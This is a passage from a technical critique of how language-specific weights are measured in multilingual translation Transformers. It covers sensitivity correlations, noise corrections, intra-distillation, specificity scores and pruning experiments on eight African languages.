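Scores can also differ between layers for reasons unrelated to language. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that in a simple feed-forward network without biases, the signed products of weight and slope add up to the same total in every layer. The average product is therefore smaller in layers with more weights, whatever the data. The proof covers networks with ReLU and similar activation functions, but does not carry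 over exactly to Transformers because they have attention and normalisation layers. In an untrained image network, scores based on the absolute value of the product followed nearly the same pattern.

Suppose half of the weights are in one layer and half in another, the scores in the first layer are four times as large as those in the second, and the scores within each layer are half-normal and independent between the two languages. The two languages' scores then correlate at 0.32 over the whole list and at zero within each layer. Adding the common magnitudes from the previous calculation raises the correlation over the whole list to 0.48. Unused vocabulary also raises the correlation, because the weights in an input embedding table for a token that occurs in neither language's text score zero in both lists.

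A shared target language also raises the correlation. When a model translates Zulu and Wolof into English, the decoder produces English both times. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation*, measured a similar effect in models trained on TED talks in 60 languages. They scored each attention head, rather than each weight, by the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to a hypothetical switch on that head. They then normalized the scores within each attention block to remove layer-wide differences in scale, and computed rank correlations between translation directions.

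| Training directions | Directions compared | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Into English | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Out of English | Out of English | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Both | Into English | 0.898 | 0.967 |
| Both | Out of English | 0.813 | 0.762 |

The decoder correlations are more than 0.2 higher when the target is always English. However, the English sentences were also nearly the same for all the language pairs with plenty of data, so the high values do not show that the decoder processes different source languages similarly in general.

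More surprisingly, the encoder's correlations are lower when every source sentence is English than when the source languages differ. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the encoder uses a token in its input that indicates the target language to prepare its output for that language. The encoder's gradients also pass back through the decoder, so the target language affects them anyway. It is therefore worth reporting encoder and decoder correlations separately, and correlations from translation into English are not directly comparable with those from translation out of English. In the model trained on both, the heads' scores for translation into and out of English correlated at only 0.44 in the encoder and 0.49 in the decoder.

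### Sampling noise

A sensitivity list is an estimate from a sample of text, so another sample would give slightly different scores. The random errors in the Zulu and Wolof lists are unrelated to each other, so they lower the correlation even if the model uses its weights the same way for both languages.

The standard correction needs the reliability of each list, which is the correlation one would expect between two lists for the same language computed from separate samples of the same size. If the reliabilities are ρ_a and ρ_b, then

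$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$$

Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between Zulu and Wolof for the less sensitive 90% of weights in one of their models. With hypothetical split-half reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation without noise would be 0.57 / √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.76.

To estimate reliability, the experimenter splits the text for one language into two halves, computes a list from each and correlates the two lists. Because each list is based on only half the text, this correlation h underestimates the reliability of the full list, which the Spearman–Brown formula estimates as 2h / (1 + h). If 0.7 and 0.8 in the example were uncorrected correlations between halves, the full lists would have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.89, and the corrected correlation between languages would be 0.67 instead of 0.76. A paper that corrects for reliability therefore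 has to specify whether it reports the correlation between halves or the reliability of the full list.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies both formulas to a different measurement, the change in a language model's accuracy on each question when the prompt contains irrelevant text. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 over eight models on one set of questions and 0.50 on another. Correlations between different models were near zero, far too low for noise of this size to explain.

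Noise probably doesn't matter this much for sensitivity lists. If the slopes are normally distributed around zero and every batch contains new text, the half-normal example has a reliability of 0.51 with one batch, 0.91 with ten and 0.998 with 500, so with 500 batches the correction would hardly change anything. A measured reliability of 0.7 with 500 batches would suggest that a few unusual sentences or rare tokens dominate the scores.

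For Wolof, though, 500 large batches would reuse the same few sentences, and both sets of 250 would contain them. The scores from the two halves would agree closely, but this agreement would not measure how much the scores would change on other Wolof text. The experimenter should therefore divide the sentences between the two halves before drawing any batches.

Xu and colleagues do not report a split-half test. The closest published tests of reliability concern circuits, the sets of connections between model components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the importance of each connection in GPT-2 small varies across inputs. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they computed importance exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated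 it from gradients.

Averaging reduces this variation considerably. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent inputs has a random error of about 3%. Even so, when Méloux and colleagues drew new samples from the same data and selected the most important connections each time, two circuits shared on average only 56% of their combined connections. This is partly because a small error can move a connection across the selection cut-off. A correlation over the whole list has no cut-off, so it may be much more stable than any set of weights chosen from the list.

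### Controls

The most useful control is to compare a language with itself. The same sentences, translated into every language, are divided into halves A and B. Correlating Zulu's scores on half A with its scores on half B gives a ceiling for the correlation between Zulu on half A and Wolof on half B. The two correlations use the same amount of text, and the noise per list is also the same if the Wolof scores are about as reliable as the Zulu scores. If the ceiling is 0.75 and the correlation between Zulu and Wolof is 0.70, noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.70 and 1. If the ceiling is 0.99, noise cannot explain a correlation of 0.70.

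A floor is just as important, because the two lists share the same weight magnitudes and would correlate even if their slopes were unrelated. To find it, the experimenter can shuffle the Zulu slopes among the weights of each matrix, multiply them by the real magnitudes and correlate the result with the Wolof list. Shuffling removes any match between the two languages' slopes at particular weights but keeps the magnitudes and the differences in scale between matrices. Unlike the figure of 0.39, this floor does not depend on assuming half-normal distributions.

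Rank correlation rules out a handful of enormous scores as the cause of the result, but it does not remove the effect of magnitude. Correlating the logarithms of the scores also limits the influence of large values, yet in the half-normal example it gives 0.50, higher than the Pearson value of 0.39. The logarithm turns the product of magnitude and slope into a sum, and each contributes half of the sum's variance. Rank correlation also gives the millions of weights that barely affect any translation as much influence as the others, so it is best to report it alongside the Pearson correlation.

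To keep differences in scale between layers from inflating the correlation, the experimenter can compute it within each matrix and average the results. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) show that this can matter a great deal, though they compared estimated importance with exact importance rather than one language with another. In VGG-11, an image classifier, the rank correlation between exact importance and scores computed from the filters' weights was 0.983 across all layers but averaged only 0.627 within a layer, so most of the apparent agreement was about which layers mattered. In DenseNet-201, another image network, the two figures were similar, at 0.817 and 0.836.

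Dividing each sensitivity by the weight's magnitude leaves the average absolute slope, which removes the common-magnitude effect entirely and requires no new runs of the model. As *Data-dependent Pruning to find the Winning Lottery Ticket* (2020) points out, a low sensitivity can come from a small weight or a small slope, and only the slope depends on the data. If a neuron never activates on Zulu text, its weights have a slope of zero on Zulu, however large they are. However, the slope alone does not estimate the effect of deleting the weight.

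A weight's slope depends partly on its input, so a neuron with large outputs on all text tends to give its outgoing weights large slopes in every language. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, proved that for several training objectives a weight's expected slope cannot exceed a factor shared by all weights times the square root of its Fisher information. In reinforcement learning on mathematics with a language model of 1.7 billion weights, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest slopes, compared with 1% by chance. They did not compare languages, but the result suggests that correlations between slopes alone will also have a baseline well above zero.

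Using matched content in each language rules out differences in subject and style. Matching is necessary even within one language, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, using English sentences built from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same group but almost no shared connections between circuits from different groups. Paraphrasing made less difference in Méloux and colleagues' tests, where circuits still shared about 80% of their combined connections, so the effect probably depends on how much the wording changes.

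In translation into English, Zulu and Wolof sentences with the same meaning share identical English references, which may raise the correlation in the decoder. Comparing Zulu on half A with Wolof on half A, and then with Wolof on half B, shows how large this effect is. Both comparisons use the same languages, so the difference comes from the sentences.

### What a correlation leaves open

Even after all these controls, a correlation summarizes two whole lists and does not identify individual weights. A correlation of 0.9 could mean that 90% of the weights have identical scores for Zulu and Wolof while the other 10% have unrelated scores. Those 24 million weights would be worth examining. The same correlation could also mean that every weight's score differs slightly between the languages and no group stands out.

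A high correlation between two languages' sensitivity lists does not rule out weights specialised for one of them. If 24,200 weights of average sensitivity for Zulu had no effect on Wolof, they would change the correlation by far less than 0.01, but deleting them might still damage Zulu translation.

Correlations are better suited to comparing languages than to locating the weights behind their similarities and differences, which requires comparing scores one weight at a time. Chiang and colleagues used correlations to choose languages to train together. Their shared model scored 9.0 BLEU from English to Belarusian. Further training raised this to 13.1 with a random group of languages, and to 15.2 with only the languages whose decoder scores correlated with Belarusian above 0.80. The method was not reliable for every language. For Galician, a group chosen by clustering the same scores gave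 21.0 BLEU, compared with 23.1 for a random group.

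## The eight-language experiment, with and without intra-distillation

Xu and colleagues trained two models on the same eight African languages, one in the usual way and one with intra-distillation, which penalises a model if its output depends on which neurons are switched off. The second model translated better, and its sensitivity lists differed more between languages. They concluded that intra-distillation makes weights more language-specific and that this improves translation.

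### Languages, data and model

| Language | Branch | Sentence pairs with English | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Benue-Congo | 2,100,000 | 46% |
| Zulu | Benue-Congo | 1,200,000 | 26% |
| Chewa | Benue-Congo | 693,000 | 15% |
| Ganda | Benue-Congo | 278,000 | 6% |
| Umbundu | Benue-Congo | 193,000 | 4% |
| Kimbundu | Benue-Congo | 82,000 | 1.8% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | North-Central Atlantic | 18,000 | 0.4% |
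| Wolof | North-Central Atlantic | 9,000 | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues sampled training sentences in proportion to the size of each dataset. With about 30 tokens per sentence, a batch of 30,000 tokens would contain around 460 Swahili sentence pairs and two Wolof ones.

The two Atlantic languages also have the least data. A low correlation between Zulu and Wolof could therefore come from the distance between the languages or the 130-fold difference in training text. The amount of text may well matter. *Exploring Intrinsic Language-specific Subspaces in Fine-tuning Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained translation model with a separate small set of weights for each language, and found that languages with more data needed much smaller sets.

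Both models are Transformers with 242 million weights, six encoder layers, six decoder layers, and 16 attention heads per block. Xu and colleagues trained them for at most 100,000 steps and tested translation into and out of English on FLORES-200.

### How intra-distillation works

Xu, Koehn and Murray introduced intra-distillation in 2022 to make the many low-sensitivity weights in a model contribute more, a goal unrelated to language-specific weights. They measured how balanced a model is by the standard deviation of its sensitivities.

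Their derivation starts from two random groups of weights, A and B. The sensitivity of a group is the absolute change in loss when the whole group is set to zero. The difference between the two groups' sensitivities has an upper bound:

$$\Big|\,|\mathcal{L}(\Theta)-\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{-A})| - |\mathcal{L}(\Theta)-\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{-B})|\,\Big| \le |\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{-A})-\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{-B})|$$

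If removing parameter group A gives the same loss as removing group B, the two groups are equally sensitive. Xu, Koehn and Murray compared the model's predictions in the two cases instead of its losses, since identical predictions give identical losses.

In the eight-language experiment, each training step works like this:

1. Run a batch through the model with dropout, which disables the weights attached to the neurons it switches off.
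2. Run the same batch again with a different random set of neurons switched off.
3. Compute the translation loss for each run and average the two.
4. For each token of the translation, compare the probabilities from the two runs with their average, and compute the divergence below.
5. Multiply the divergence by 5, add it to the translation loss and update the weights.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of probabilities and p̄ is their average, the divergence is

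$$\mathcal{L}_{id} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_i)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the two runs give the correct one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, the four KL terms add up to 0.098, and the divergence is half that, 0.049. Multiplied by 5, it adds 0.25 to an average translation loss of 0.37. If both runs gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, the divergence would be zero despite the bad prediction, so training still needs the translation loss.

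The derivation concerns large random groups of weights, so it doesn't guarantee that individual weights become equally sensitive. A model can also reduce the penalty by making every group so unimportant that switching one off changes very little.

The evidence that low-sensitivity weights contribute more with intra-distillation comes from a pruning test on a German-to-English model. Xu, Koehn and Murray removed weights in order of sensitivity, starting with the lowest. When they increased the share removed from 40% to 50%, the model with intra-distillation lost about 20 BLEU, compared with less than 3 for the ordinary model.

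### Translation quality

Xu and colleagues group the languages by the amount of training data. High-resource languages have at least a million sentence pairs, and very low-resource languages have fewer than 100,000. The averages are only consistent with two high-resource, four low-resource and two very low-resource languages, so Xu and colleagues presumably counted Kimbundu as low-resource despite its 82,000 pairs.

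| Direction | Languages | Regular training | With intra-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | High-resource | 31.70 | 33.30 |
| Into English | Low-resource | 12.57 | 13.63 |
| Into English | Very low-resource | 6.92 | 8.05 |
| Into English | All eight | 15.94 | 17.15 |
| Out of English | High-resource | 34.14 | 35.05 |
| Out of English | Very low-resource | 5.75 | 5.69 |
| Out of English | All eight | 15.71 | 16.07 |

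The table omits the results for translation from English into low-resource languages, where the paper gives 11.47 for regular training and 13.79 for intra-distillation. The second figure must be a misprint, because it would make the average over all eight languages 17.08, not the reported 16.07. The other numbers imply about 11.8.

Translation into English improved by an average of 1.21 BLEU, with gains in all three groups. Translation out of English improved by an average of only 0.36 BLEU, and the very low-resource languages did not improve. Xu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so the smaller gain could be partly due to chance.

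Intra-distillation also helps models that translate only one language pair and so have no other source languages to separate. Better translation is therefore not in itself evidence that weights have become more language-specific. Xu, Koehn and Murray trained a separate model of 50 million weights to translate each of eight languages, including Arabic and Polish, into English. With three runs per batch instead of two, intra-distillation raised average BLEU from 30.46 to 34.00. In a larger English-to-German model trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, it raised BLEU from 27.56 to 28.62.

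*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had already used nearly the same training loss, also with two runs and a weight of 5. Dropout leaves only part of the network active during training, whereas the finished model uses all of it. *R-Drop* penalised differences between the two runs to reduce this mismatch, not to even out sensitivities.

They also checked whether the improvement came from the extra computation. On German to English, their ordinary model scored 34.64 BLEU. Doubling the batch size raised this to 34.93, and so did running each batch twice without the divergence penalty. The full method reached 37.25, so nearly all of the gain came from the penalty, at least for this language pair.

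Xu, Koehn and Murray acknowledge that balance alone is not enough for good translation, since a model whose weights are all zero is perfectly balanced but cannot translate. Comparing BLEU scores with and without the penalty does not show whether the benefit comes from more even sensitivities, greater consistency under dropout or less overfitting.

### How the correlations changed

For translation into English, the correlation between sensitivity lists fell for every pair of languages, both among the most sensitive 10% of weights and among the other 90%. In the 90% group, the correlation between Zulu and Wolof fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Correlations fell much less in the top 10%, where they stayed above 0.9. For translation out of English, Xu and colleagues correlated the sensitivities of all the weights together, and these correlations also fell.

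They interpret the top 10% as mostly language-agnostic and believe most language-specific weights are in the rest. On this reading, intra-distillation improves translation by making some weights contribute more to one language and less to the others. This fits a common view of multilingual translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still describes balancing language-specific and shared representations as a central challenge.

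The decline in all 28 pairs is weaker evidence than 28 independent declines would be, because every comparison uses the same two models. For example, if intra-distillation changed the distribution of weight magnitudes, that would affect all eight sensitivity lists and could lower every correlation.

The larger decline among less sensitive weights doesn't show whether they become language-specific either. Intra-distillation is meant to make those weights contribute more, so their sensitivities should change most in either case. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether they chose the top 10% of weights separately for each language or from an average across languages. The top 10% probably differ between the two models, however they were chosen.

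### Could more even sensitivities explain the fall?

A correlation can fall because the differences between two lists grow or because the variation they have in common shrinks. Suppose the Zulu and Wolof lists each have a variance of 100 in the regular model. If each list is the sum of a common part and an independent part of its own, a correlation of 0.67 means that the common part has a variance of 67. The correlation could then fall to 0.57 in either of these ways:

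| | Common variance | Each list's own variance | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular model | 67 | 33 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Languages differ more | 67 | 51 | 118 | 0.57 |
| Common variation shrinks | 44 | 33 | 77 | 0.57 |

Only the middle row supports the claim that the weights became more language-specific. In the last row, the sensitivities for Zulu and Wolof differ exactly as much as before.

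In their appendix, Xu and colleagues report a lower standard deviation of sensitivities after intra-distillation, measured on batches from all eight languages, which favors the last row. But the standard deviation would also fall if every sensitivity shrank by the same factor, and that would leave the correlation unchanged. Xu and colleagues do not report the spread of the sensitivities relative to their mean, which is needed to tell whether they became more even.

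Weight magnitudes are a source of shared variation. In the half-normal illustration, reducing their relative variance c_θ² from 0.571 to 0.3 lowered the correlation from 0.39 to 0.29 without making any weight more language-specific.

The illustration can also start from the reported 0.67 if the two languages' slopes are allowed to correlate. With a correlation of ρ between the slopes, the formula becomes

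$$r = \frac{(1+c_\theta^2)(1+\rho\,c_G^2)-1}{(1+c_\theta^2)(1+c_G^2)-1}$$

With both c² terms at 0.571, a correlation of 0.67 requires ρ to be 0.46. If the weight magnitudes then become more even, so that c_θ² falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.62, which is about half of the reported decline. The full decline, to 0.57, would require a drastic evening of the magnitudes, with c_θ² falling to 0.17. More even magnitudes could therefore explain a good part of the result. This is only a rough guide, because the real distributions are unlikely to be half-normal.

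### Evidence from the denoising task

The best evidence for Xu and colleagues' interpretation comes from adding a second task, which they call concurrent denoising. They hid about 30% of the words in a sentence and trained both the encoder and the decoder to predict the missing words. Half of the training examples were for denoising and half were for translation. Adding intra-distillation to this training raised BLEU from 17.29 to 18.69 into English and from 15.94 to 16.37 out of English.

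Correlations between languages on the denoising task also fell with intra-distillation. But the correlation between translation and denoising in the same language rose for all eight languages. For example, the weights that mattered for translating Zulu into English became more similar to those that mattered for restoring Zulu sentences.

The translation and denoising lists come from the same model and therefore contain the same weight magnitudes, so making the magnitudes more even should lower the correlation between tasks as well. Something else must have made the two tasks more alike.

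Xu and colleagues say they expected the rise because the decoder generates text based on other text in both tasks. However, it also does so without intra-distillation, so this explains why the tasks are similar but not why they became more similar.

The rise may also not be specific to each language, since intra-distillation may have made translation and denoising share more weights in general. Comparing Zulu translation with Wolof denoising would test this. If the correlation between Zulu translation and Zulu denoising rose while the correlation between Zulu translation and Wolof denoising fell, the case for language-specific weights would be much stronger. If both rose, the change would probably be related to the tasks rather than the languages.

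### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several checks need only the two finished models. These checks should use text that neither model was trained on, because this kind of penalty reduces overfitting and the two models may therefore have memorised different amounts of the Wolof data.

| Measurement in both models | If weights became more language-specific | If only the magnitudes became more even |
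|---|---|---|
| Zulu–Wolof correlation of slopes, without the magnitudes | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Zulu–Wolof correlation after shuffling the Zulu slopes within each matrix | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Correlation between Swahili news and Swahili religious text | Changes little | Falls |

The Swahili comparison is useful even if the shared variation comes from something other than magnitudes. If intra-distillation lowers the correlation between two kinds of Swahili text as much as it does between Zulu and Wolof, differences between languages don't explain the decline.

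Repeating each kind of training with several random seeds would show how much the correlations vary between runs. In *No Parameters Left Behind*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT five times with different learning rates and compared the least sensitive 30% of weights in each model. On average, two models shared only 59.8% of these weights, compared with 30% by chance, and all five shared 35.7%. Correlations over whole lists may be more stable, but a difference of 0.10 between two single runs is hard to judge without repeats.

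The training method SAGE would make a good comparison with intra-distillation. It gives each weight its own learning rate, which is generally higher when the weight's sensitivity is low, so that these weights train faster. SAGE made sensitivities less variable without penalizing differences between outputs, and it raised BLEU from 34.5 to 35.1 on German to English and from 27.3 to 27.7 on English to German.

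If a SAGE model of the eight languages had sensitivities as even and correlations as low as the intra-distilled model's, evening out the sensitivities would be enough to explain the low correlations. If its correlations stayed near those of the regular model, the penalty on differing outputs would have some further effect. R-Drop is too similar to intra-distillation to separate these explanations, but the two other controls, a doubled batch and two runs without a penalty, would show whether the extra computation affects the correlations.

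It would also help to test the correlation on a model whose language-specific weights are already known. An experimenter could build one by adding adapters, small extra layers that each process only one language. A Zulu adapter has a sensitivity of exactly zero on Wolof text, and varying its size would show how far the correlation falls.

Measures of sharing between languages need this kind of validation. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compared four such measures on 21 language models. The best measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well abilities transferred between languages, and the worst had 0.14. The best measure's correlation fell to 0.78 when models trained mainly on English were excluded.

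## Ranking weights by language and pruning them in one step

Xu and colleagues compare the sensitivity lists weight by weight to find the weights that serve mainly one language. They give each weight a specificity score, then prune the model in order of that score to see how much translation quality the more specific weights can preserve.

### The specificity score

For weight θ_i and language l, the score is

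$$D(\theta_i, l) = \frac{S(\theta_i, \mathcal{B}_l) - S(\theta_i, \mathcal{B}_{-l})}{S(\theta_i, \mathcal{B}_{-l}) + \sigma}$$

S(θ_i, B_l) is the weight's average sensitivity on 500 batches in language l, and S(θ_i, B_{-l}) is its sensitivity on mixed batches from all other training languages. The constant σ = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero.

A weight with a sensitivity of 0.03 on Zulu and 0.01 on the other languages has a Zulu score of 2. A score of 0 means the weight matters equally for Zulu and the rest, and −1 means it doesn't matter for Zulu at all. The score has almost no upper limit, and a weight with a sensitivity of 0.01 on Zulu and exactly zero elsewhere scores a million. Embedding weights for tokens that appear in only one language are therefore likely to fill the top of that language's ranking unless the experimenter ranks them separately.

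Adding 1 to the score gives

$$D(\theta_i, l) + 1 = \frac{S(\theta_i, \mathcal{B}_l) + \sigma}{S(\theta_i, \mathcal{B}_{-l}) + \sigma}$$

so ranking weights by specificity is practically the same as ranking them by the ratio of the two sensitivities. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used nearly the same ratio to find the neurons that language models need for writing computer code. They measured a neuron's importance by its average absolute activation, and divided its importance on code by its importance on general text plus a small constant.

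The ratio removes one of the problems with correlations because the weight's magnitude cancels out. But a weight very close to zero can then rank first, even though deleting it changes almost nothing.

### High scores for weights that hardly matter

Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 0.30 on Zulu and 0.20 on the other languages, which gives it a score of 0.5. Another has 0.0003 on Zulu and 0.0001 on the others, which gives it a score of 2. The second weight ranks higher, even though the first has a thousand times the effect on Zulu. According to *HomoDistil* (2023), which compresses language models by gradual pruning, removing weights of low sensitivity only marginally affects the loss.

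The table adds two more weights and compares the score with three simple alternatives. The threshold excludes every weight whose Zulu sensitivity is below 0.01, and the last column replaces σ with 0.01.

| | Zulu | Other languages | Specificity score | Difference | Score with threshold | Score with σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Weight 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | excluded | 0.02 |
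| Weight 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Weight 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Weight 3 is the best candidate for selective deletion because it matters noticeably for Zulu and much less for the other languages. The plain difference ranks it third, behind weights 4 and 1, whose deletion would harm every language. In a real model, where a few weights are enormously important to all languages, a ranking by difference would probably consist mostly of those weights.

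A sensitivity threshold excludes weights that have little effect on the language in question, and the ratio still ranks the rest. The cut-off is arbitrary, so several are worth trying, such as keeping the most sensitive 5%, 10% and 20% of weights for that language. A larger σ has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off.

Xu and colleagues' σ may already do some of this, depending on the scale of the sensitivities, which are much smaller in a real model than in the table. If the gradient over 242 million weights has a length of 1, the typical slope is about 0.00006, and a weight of 0.03 has a sensitivity of about 0.000002. That is 200 times σ, so the constant would affect only the least sensitive weights. If the software sums the loss over a batch of 30,000 tokens instead of averaging it, every sensitivity is 30,000 times larger and σ has practically no effect.

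Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built importance into the selection in another way. They took the most sensitive 1% of weights for one language and excluded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for five other languages. Every remaining weight matters for the chosen language, but a weight that just misses the top 1% for Chinese is treated as unimportant for Chinese.

*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) shrinks image models and makes them forget part of their training data at the same time. It compares each weight group's gradients on the data to forget with its gradients on the data to keep, again as a ratio with a small constant. It then standardises this ratio, divides an ordinary importance score by it, and prunes the groups with the lowest results. The pruned groups can therefore include both those that matter mostly for the unwanted data and those that don't matter for any data.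 This makes sense for compression, but a search for Zulu weights needs to favour weights with high importance, because deleting weights that do nothing doesn't show which ones Zulu depends on.

### Noise in the scores

With 500 batches per list and normally distributed slopes, each sensitivity has a random error of about 3.4%, so the ratio of two sensitivities has an error of about 4.8%. If all 242 million weights were equally sensitive to all languages, the highest score expected by chance would be only about 0.3.

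The averages for many weights are probably less reliable than this. If a weight responds only to a rare word that appears in about two of the 500 batches, its average depends on those two batches and has a random error of around 70%. If the Zulu sample happened to contain four such batches and the mixed sample one, the weight would score 3 even with no real difference between the languages.

A simple adjustment is to lower the Zulu sensitivity by two standard errors and raise the other by two before computing the score. With standard errors of 3.4%, the score of weight 1 in the table falls from 0.50 to 0.31. If both sensitivities of weight 2 have a standard error of 0.0001, its score falls from 2 to −0.67, so the high score could easily be chance. A threshold is still needed because the standard errors shrink with enough text, and weight 2 then returns to the top of the list for a difference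 that is real but has no practical effect.

Standardised scores don't solve this either. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) selected neurons whose activation for a language was more than two standard deviations above average. This kind of rule, applied to one weight's sensitivities on eight languages, ignores the size of the weight's effect and the size of the difference between languages. If a weight has the same sensitivity on seven languages and a slightly higher one on Zulu, its Zulu sensitivity is √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations above average, which is the highest score possible with eight languages, however small the difference.

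### What the other languages' batches contain

The specificity score also depends on how the experimenter combines the other seven languages. Xu and colleagues say only that the batches of these languages are mixed. If the batches follow the proportions of the training data, Swahili makes up 62% of the comparison text for Zulu, and Wolof makes up 0.3%.

Suppose a weight has a sensitivity of 0.01 on Zulu, 0.10 on Wolof and 0.005 on each of the other languages. Its average sensitivity on all languages except Zulu, taken in those proportions, is about 0.0053, so its Zulu score is 0.90. It looks fairly specific to Zulu even though it matters ten times as much for Wolof. If every language counts equally, its Zulu score is −0.46.

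Mixing languages within a batch causes a different problem, because slopes of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. A weight of 1 with a slope of +0.1 on Zulu and Swahili and −0.1 on Chewa has a sensitivity of 0.1 on each language, so it isn't specific to any of them. But in a batch that is half Swahili and half Chewa, its slope is zero, and its Zulu score is ten million. Scoring each language in its own batches and averaging the results avoids this.

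Even an equally weighted average can make a weight that two languages share look specific to each of them. If a weight has a sensitivity of 0.01 on Zulu and Swahili and zero on the other six languages, it scores 6 for both. Comparing its sensitivity on Zulu with the highest among the other languages, rather than with their average, gives a score of 0. This stricter comparison is probably better for these eight languages, since six of them belong to the same branch.

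### The pruning test

Xu and colleagues used the score in a one-shot unstructured pruning test on the ordinary eight-language model and the one trained with intra-distillation:

1. Compute the specificity of every weight.
2. Set aside the most sensitive 10% of weights, about 24 million, and leave them in place.
3. Sort the remaining 218 million from least to most language-specific.
4. Set a growing share of them to zero, starting with the least specific, without retraining.
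5. Translate the test sentences at each stage and plot the average loss of BLEU over the eight languages.

The top 10% of weights were kept because their sensitivities are so similar across languages that they would rank among the least language-specific and be pruned early. Removing them brings BLEU close to zero, which makes it impossible to measure how useful the more language-specific weights are.

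The model with intra-distillation lost BLEU more slowly than the ordinary model when translating into and out of English. Xu and colleagues conclude that its more language-specific weights contribute more to translation.

The model with intra-distillation began with the higher average BLEU, so a lower starting point does not explain its slower loss. The slower loss in both directions is also somewhat reassuring, because translation out of English had improved much less than translation into English.

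Xu and colleagues do not explain how they turned eight rankings into one pruning order. This matters because each weight has eight specificity scores, and the weights at the bottom of Zulu's ranking are not the shared ones. The next table shows the scores of three weights when all the other languages count equally. The first weight has a sensitivity of 0.01 on every language, and the other two have 0.08 on their main language and 0.01 on the rest.

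| | Zulu score | Swahili score | Highest of the eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared equally by all languages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mainly for Zulu | 7 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Mainly for Swahili | −0.5 | 7 | 7 |

Pruning by highest score removes the shared weight first and keeps the other two, whereas pruning by Zulu's own ranking removes the Swahili weight first. An experimenter could prune a separate model for each language by that language's ranking, test each model on its own language and average the eight results. This would test whether Zulu translation, for example, can do without the weights of other languages, not whether language-specific weights are important in general.

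In the explanation for keeping the top 10%, the shared weights are pruned early. This fits a single combined order better, but it is only a hint. The exact rule would have to come from the public code repository that Xu and colleagues link to. The paper doesn't report pruning in random order or in order of sensitivity alone.

### What the slower loss supports

The result shows that removing less specific weights harms the model with intra-distillation less than the ordinary model, as long as the top 10% stays. This may be because the remaining specific weights or the protected 10% contribute more, or because the removed weights contributed less. The BLEU curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

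The test also never removes the most language-specific weights from an otherwise intact model. If these weights matter as much as Xu and colleagues believe, deleting them first should do more damage than deleting the same number of less specific weights with similar sensitivity.

Comparing the two models at the same pruning percentage is also problematic because that percentage can correspond to different score cutoffs. The least specific half of the prunable weights might score below 0.1 in one model and below 0.3 in the other. The models also differ in overall quality and in their distribution of sensitivities. Intra-distillation trains a model to give the same output when different neurons are missing, so the resulting model may tolerate many kinds of deletion better, whether or not the deletion follows a language ranking.

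Some evidence contradicts that last explanation. When Xu, Koehn and Murray pruned their German-to-English models in order of sensitivity alone, the model with intra-distillation lost BLEU faster than the one without it. So intra-distillation does not protect a model from every kind of pruning, and the order in which weights are removed seems to matter a great deal.

However, those models were much smaller and translated from only one language. Pruning the eight-language models by sensitivity alone would settle much of this question. If intra-distillation made them lose BLEU faster when pruned by sensitivity but more slowly when pruned by specificity, general robustness could not explain the difference. If it made them lose BLEU more slowly under both rankings, or in random order as well, the specificity ranking would explain little.

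The average over eight languages doesn't show which languages pruning damages, and it can decline slowly even if translation from some of them fails completely. In the ordinary model, Swahili and Zulu account for half of the total BLEU into English. If pruning completely destroyed translation from the two very low-resource languages, the average would fall by only 1.73 BLEU, the same as if Swahili and Zulu each lost about 22% of their score.

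### Deleting many weights at once

Specificity scores describe one weight at a time, whereas the pruning test removes millions together. The combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects:

| Two weights | Loss added by deleting the first | By deleting the second | Sum | By deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for a correct translation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
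| They add up to the right value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
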